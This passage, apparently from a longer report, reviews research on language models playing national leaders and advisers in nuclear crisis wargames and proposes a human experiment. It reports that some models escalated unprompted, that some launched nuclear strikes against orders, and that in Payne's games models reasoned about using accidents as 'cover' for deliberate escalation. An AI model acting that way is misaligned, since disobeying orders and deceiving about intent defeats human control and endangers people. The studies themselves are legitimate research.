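Researchers have used large language models, the text-producing AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, to simulate national leaders because the models can play hundreds of games with few resources. In the best-known early study, published in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and with no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base, the only model that had not been trained on human ratings of its answers, escalated most severely.

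*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that most actions were still peaceful and nuclear attacks were rare. It also describes a 2025 study of 12 later models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering. In simulations, the models took catastrophic actions without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes against orders. The extra reasoning did not prevent this.

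Elbaum and Panter think such results have caused too much alarm. They repeated part of Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral-7B, and made two changes that require no technical skill. They lowered the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's wording is, and added a short instruction to the prompt.

| Change to the set-up | Fall in the average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Temperature lowered from 1.0 to 0.5 | 38% |
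| Temperature lowered from 1.0 to 0.01 | 48% |
| Fifty words of advice on how escalation works | 8% |
| Instruction to write down how to balance aims and risks | 28% |
| Instruction to write down ways to de-escalate | 57% |

Nuclear attacks disappeared with the last instruction, but they had already been rare, averaging 0.08 per country per game, or about six in total across ten games with eight countries each. The drop of more than 80 percent in other violent actions is a more reliable result.

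The experiment shows that escalation depends partly on how someone sets up the model. It does not show that the calmer answers were better, because Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A model told to think about de-escalation would presumably recommend restraint after the radar station strike whether the neighbour had lost control or was preparing a second attack. Elbaum and Panter also tested only one model, though they chose a small one with little safety training to make the test harder.

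### Hidden accidents in Payne's nuclear games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a newer set of games that includes accidents. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both leaders announced an intention, then secretly chose an action that could differ from it. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

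Once a leader escalated to nuclear threats, there was a 5, 10 or 15 percent chance that the computer would replace the chosen action with one up to three steps more extreme. The change represented a technical failure, a misunderstanding or an officer acting without permission. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. That side could tell its opponent, who then had to decide whether to believe it, like the ally in the radar station case.

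Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games, and Payne quotes several passages in which models reasoned about exploiting them. Claude wrote that its accidental escalation might "provide cover" for a deliberate one. Gemini planned to use its new reputation for recklessness to keep territory. The danger discussed earlier, under notices of lost control, was that a guilty state would pretend its attack was an accident. These games suggest that a state might also let its rival think a real accident was deliberate because it likes the effect.

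GPT-5.2 started an all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser action it had chosen. In one of these games, it ordered several nuclear strikes on military targets, which it described as controlled and strictly limited. The simulated accident raised this order by three steps, to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. An accident is more dangerous when the player has already escalated most of the way, which is a reason for armed forces not to operate close to the limit during a crisis.

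At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. These figures are better evidence about the games than about how a model would act in a real crisis. Players in one scenario were told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. In another, whoever held more territory after 15 turns won everything.

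League and Dawson, researchers at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that the goals assigned to AI players cause much of the escalation. Their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), describes a game between two nuclear powers with a border dispute. When the AI players set their own aims, they avoided war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons when the researchers ordered that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

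League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say so few runs cannot settle the matter. Their players could also write their own moves, while Payne's had to choose from a list. Either difference might explain the calmer games. The other explanation they discuss is that models learn from writing on nuclear strategy, which contains far more about threats than about compromise.

Payne's own figures suggest that the set-up and the model both matter. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Claude typically reached the same very high level of escalation with or without a deadline. The result about deadlines may be the most practical one for a council, because if officials ask a model for advice and say that ministers must decide by six o'clock, the deadline itself might change the advice. Nobody has shown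 this for advice on a stray drone, but officials could easily test it by asking the same question without the deadline.

### Language models as advisers

Leaders are much more likely to ask a model for advice than to let it command. The largest test of such advice is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI. The researchers gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, about half of them on escalation. They varied the country the model was advising and the wording of the question, asked each version five times, and collected about 380,000 answers.

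In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Zhipu's GLM. Most of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 percent of its answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent.

It is tempting to set this 1.9 percent against Payne's 95 percent and conclude that models are much safer as advisers than as leaders. Part of the gap is arithmetic. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players, so each gave about 31 chances to use a nuclear weapon. If the chance were 1.9 percent each time and every choice were independent, the probability of at least one use in a game would be:

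1 − 0.981³¹ ≈ 0.45

So a rate that looks small per answer would lead to nuclear use in almost half of such games. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the goals, the deadlines and how the models react to each other.

The inconsistency of the models' answers may matter more to a council than their harshness. Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, shuffling the order of the options, which should not affect good advice. All five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. An official who asks once and gets a confident answer cannot know whether asking again would produce a different one. Seven of the eight models also recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, though the scenarios were otherwise identical.

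The language a model reasons in can also affect its advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) compared English with Japanese and, according to Jensen and colleagues, found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. NATO governments work in more than 20 languages. If officials in Warsaw and Lisbon put the same question to the same model in their own languages, they might receive different advice and each think it was neutral.

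A planner might also use a model to predict how the other allies will react, but the experiment on the misfiring weapon gives a reason for caution. In it, Lamparth and colleagues also had three models simulate teams of human players. The models matched the experts on roughly half of the possible actions. But the simulated players rarely disagreed, and describing all of them as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they chose. A Council simulated this way would reach consensus easily and leave out the objections that take up most of a real meeting. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well simulate disagreement better.

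### Why the results do not add up

Each of these studies placed its players in a different position, and only one of them was built around an autonomous weapon's accident.

| Study | Who or what decided | Role | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2020 | Human players | Rival countries | A crisis between forces with autonomous weapons |
| Lin-Greenberg | 28 people with military experience; 158 officers in the survey | Military planners of the country that lost an aircraft | A rival shot down a drone or a crewed aircraft on purpose |
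| Lamparth and colleagues | 214 experts; GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Advisers to the owner of the weapon | An AI-enabled weapon misfired and killed people |
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2 | Leaders | Nothing at first, an invasion or a cyberattack |
| Elbaum and Panter | Mistral-7B | Leaders | Nothing at first |
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash | Leaders | A nuclear crisis, with occasional hidden accidents |
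| Jensen and colleagues | Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Advisers | Separate questions on nuclear policy |

None of these studies had people play the government that suffered the accident, which is the position of the ally and the Council in the radar station case. Given Lin-Greenberg's finding that deaths provoke people and Wong's remark about the first casualties, it is reasonable to expect the ally to be angry. We can only guess whether it would be less angry than if a pilot had made the same mistake. People might forgive a machine more easily because it has no intentions, or they might be angrier at a government that sent an armed aircraft it could not control.

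The choice of players also matters. Lin-Greenberg notes that some researchers recruit students or online gamers to get larger samples, and that scholars disagree about how differently experts behave. Unlike most experts, a NATO ambassador follows instructions from a capital and has to agree on a text with 31 others. These constraints might slow retaliation, or they might produce a statement so vague that the neighbour misreads it. Games in which each team represents one country and has half an hour cannot show which is more likely.

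The results for language models also become outdated quickly. The leading companies have released stronger models since these tests, and models from 2023 and 2026 differ greatly. The findings about method should last longer. They show that deadlines, goals, wording and repetition can all change a model's answer, and officials can test for these effects with whatever model they have.

### The experiment that is missing

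RAND's 2025 "Robot Insurgency" series is the closest exercise to a government council facing an AI incident. In its scenario, an AI takes control of robots, drones, and water and power systems. This is a much larger disaster than a single stray aircraft, and the exercise tests a national government rather than an alliance. NATO rehearses Council consultations in its crisis management exercises but publishes only outlines of the scenarios, so the allies may have practised something closer in private.

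A public experiment could use the radar station case almost as it stands. Former ambassadors and officials would play a council of eight allies, each with separate instructions and a telephone line to a "capital" in another room. Every council would face the same destroyed radar and the same two deaths. The organisers would then vary three things at random:

- In half the games the aircraft has no crew and its owner reports a loss of control. In the other half it has a pilot, and the owner reports a pilot's error.
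- Some councils receive logs that support the owner's account, and others receive only the claim.
- Some receive a software assessment that the strike was deliberate, which contradicts the radar recordings in their folders.

The first comparison would test whether a machine's mistake provokes people less than a human's. The third would measure automation bias by counting how many councils notice the contradiction. The organisers could test the claim about speed by running the clock in real time and having a second aircraft take off after 20 minutes. They would record when each council agreed on a text, what it wrote about intent, which defensive measures it chose and whether anyone proposed force.

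CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* shows that crisis games can be run as a randomised trial. In early 2023, CSIS researchers ran such games with experienced players and varied what the players knew about a rival's AI.

The main obstacle is recruiting enough people. Suppose 65 percent of councils would choose force after a pilot's error and 40 percent after a machine's. The organisers would need about 60 councils in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. With eight players per council, that is nearly 1,000 former officials, compared with the 214 experts whom Lamparth and colleagues recruited.

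A cheaper plan would follow Lin-Greenberg and use two methods. A short survey could give each of several hundred serving officials one version of the case and test whether, and by how much, they want to retaliate less when the aircraft has no pilot. The survey alone would settle whether they do, which is the simplest question in this field. Ten or twelve full council games could then show whether and how officials who disagree about the neighbour's honesty agree on a common text.
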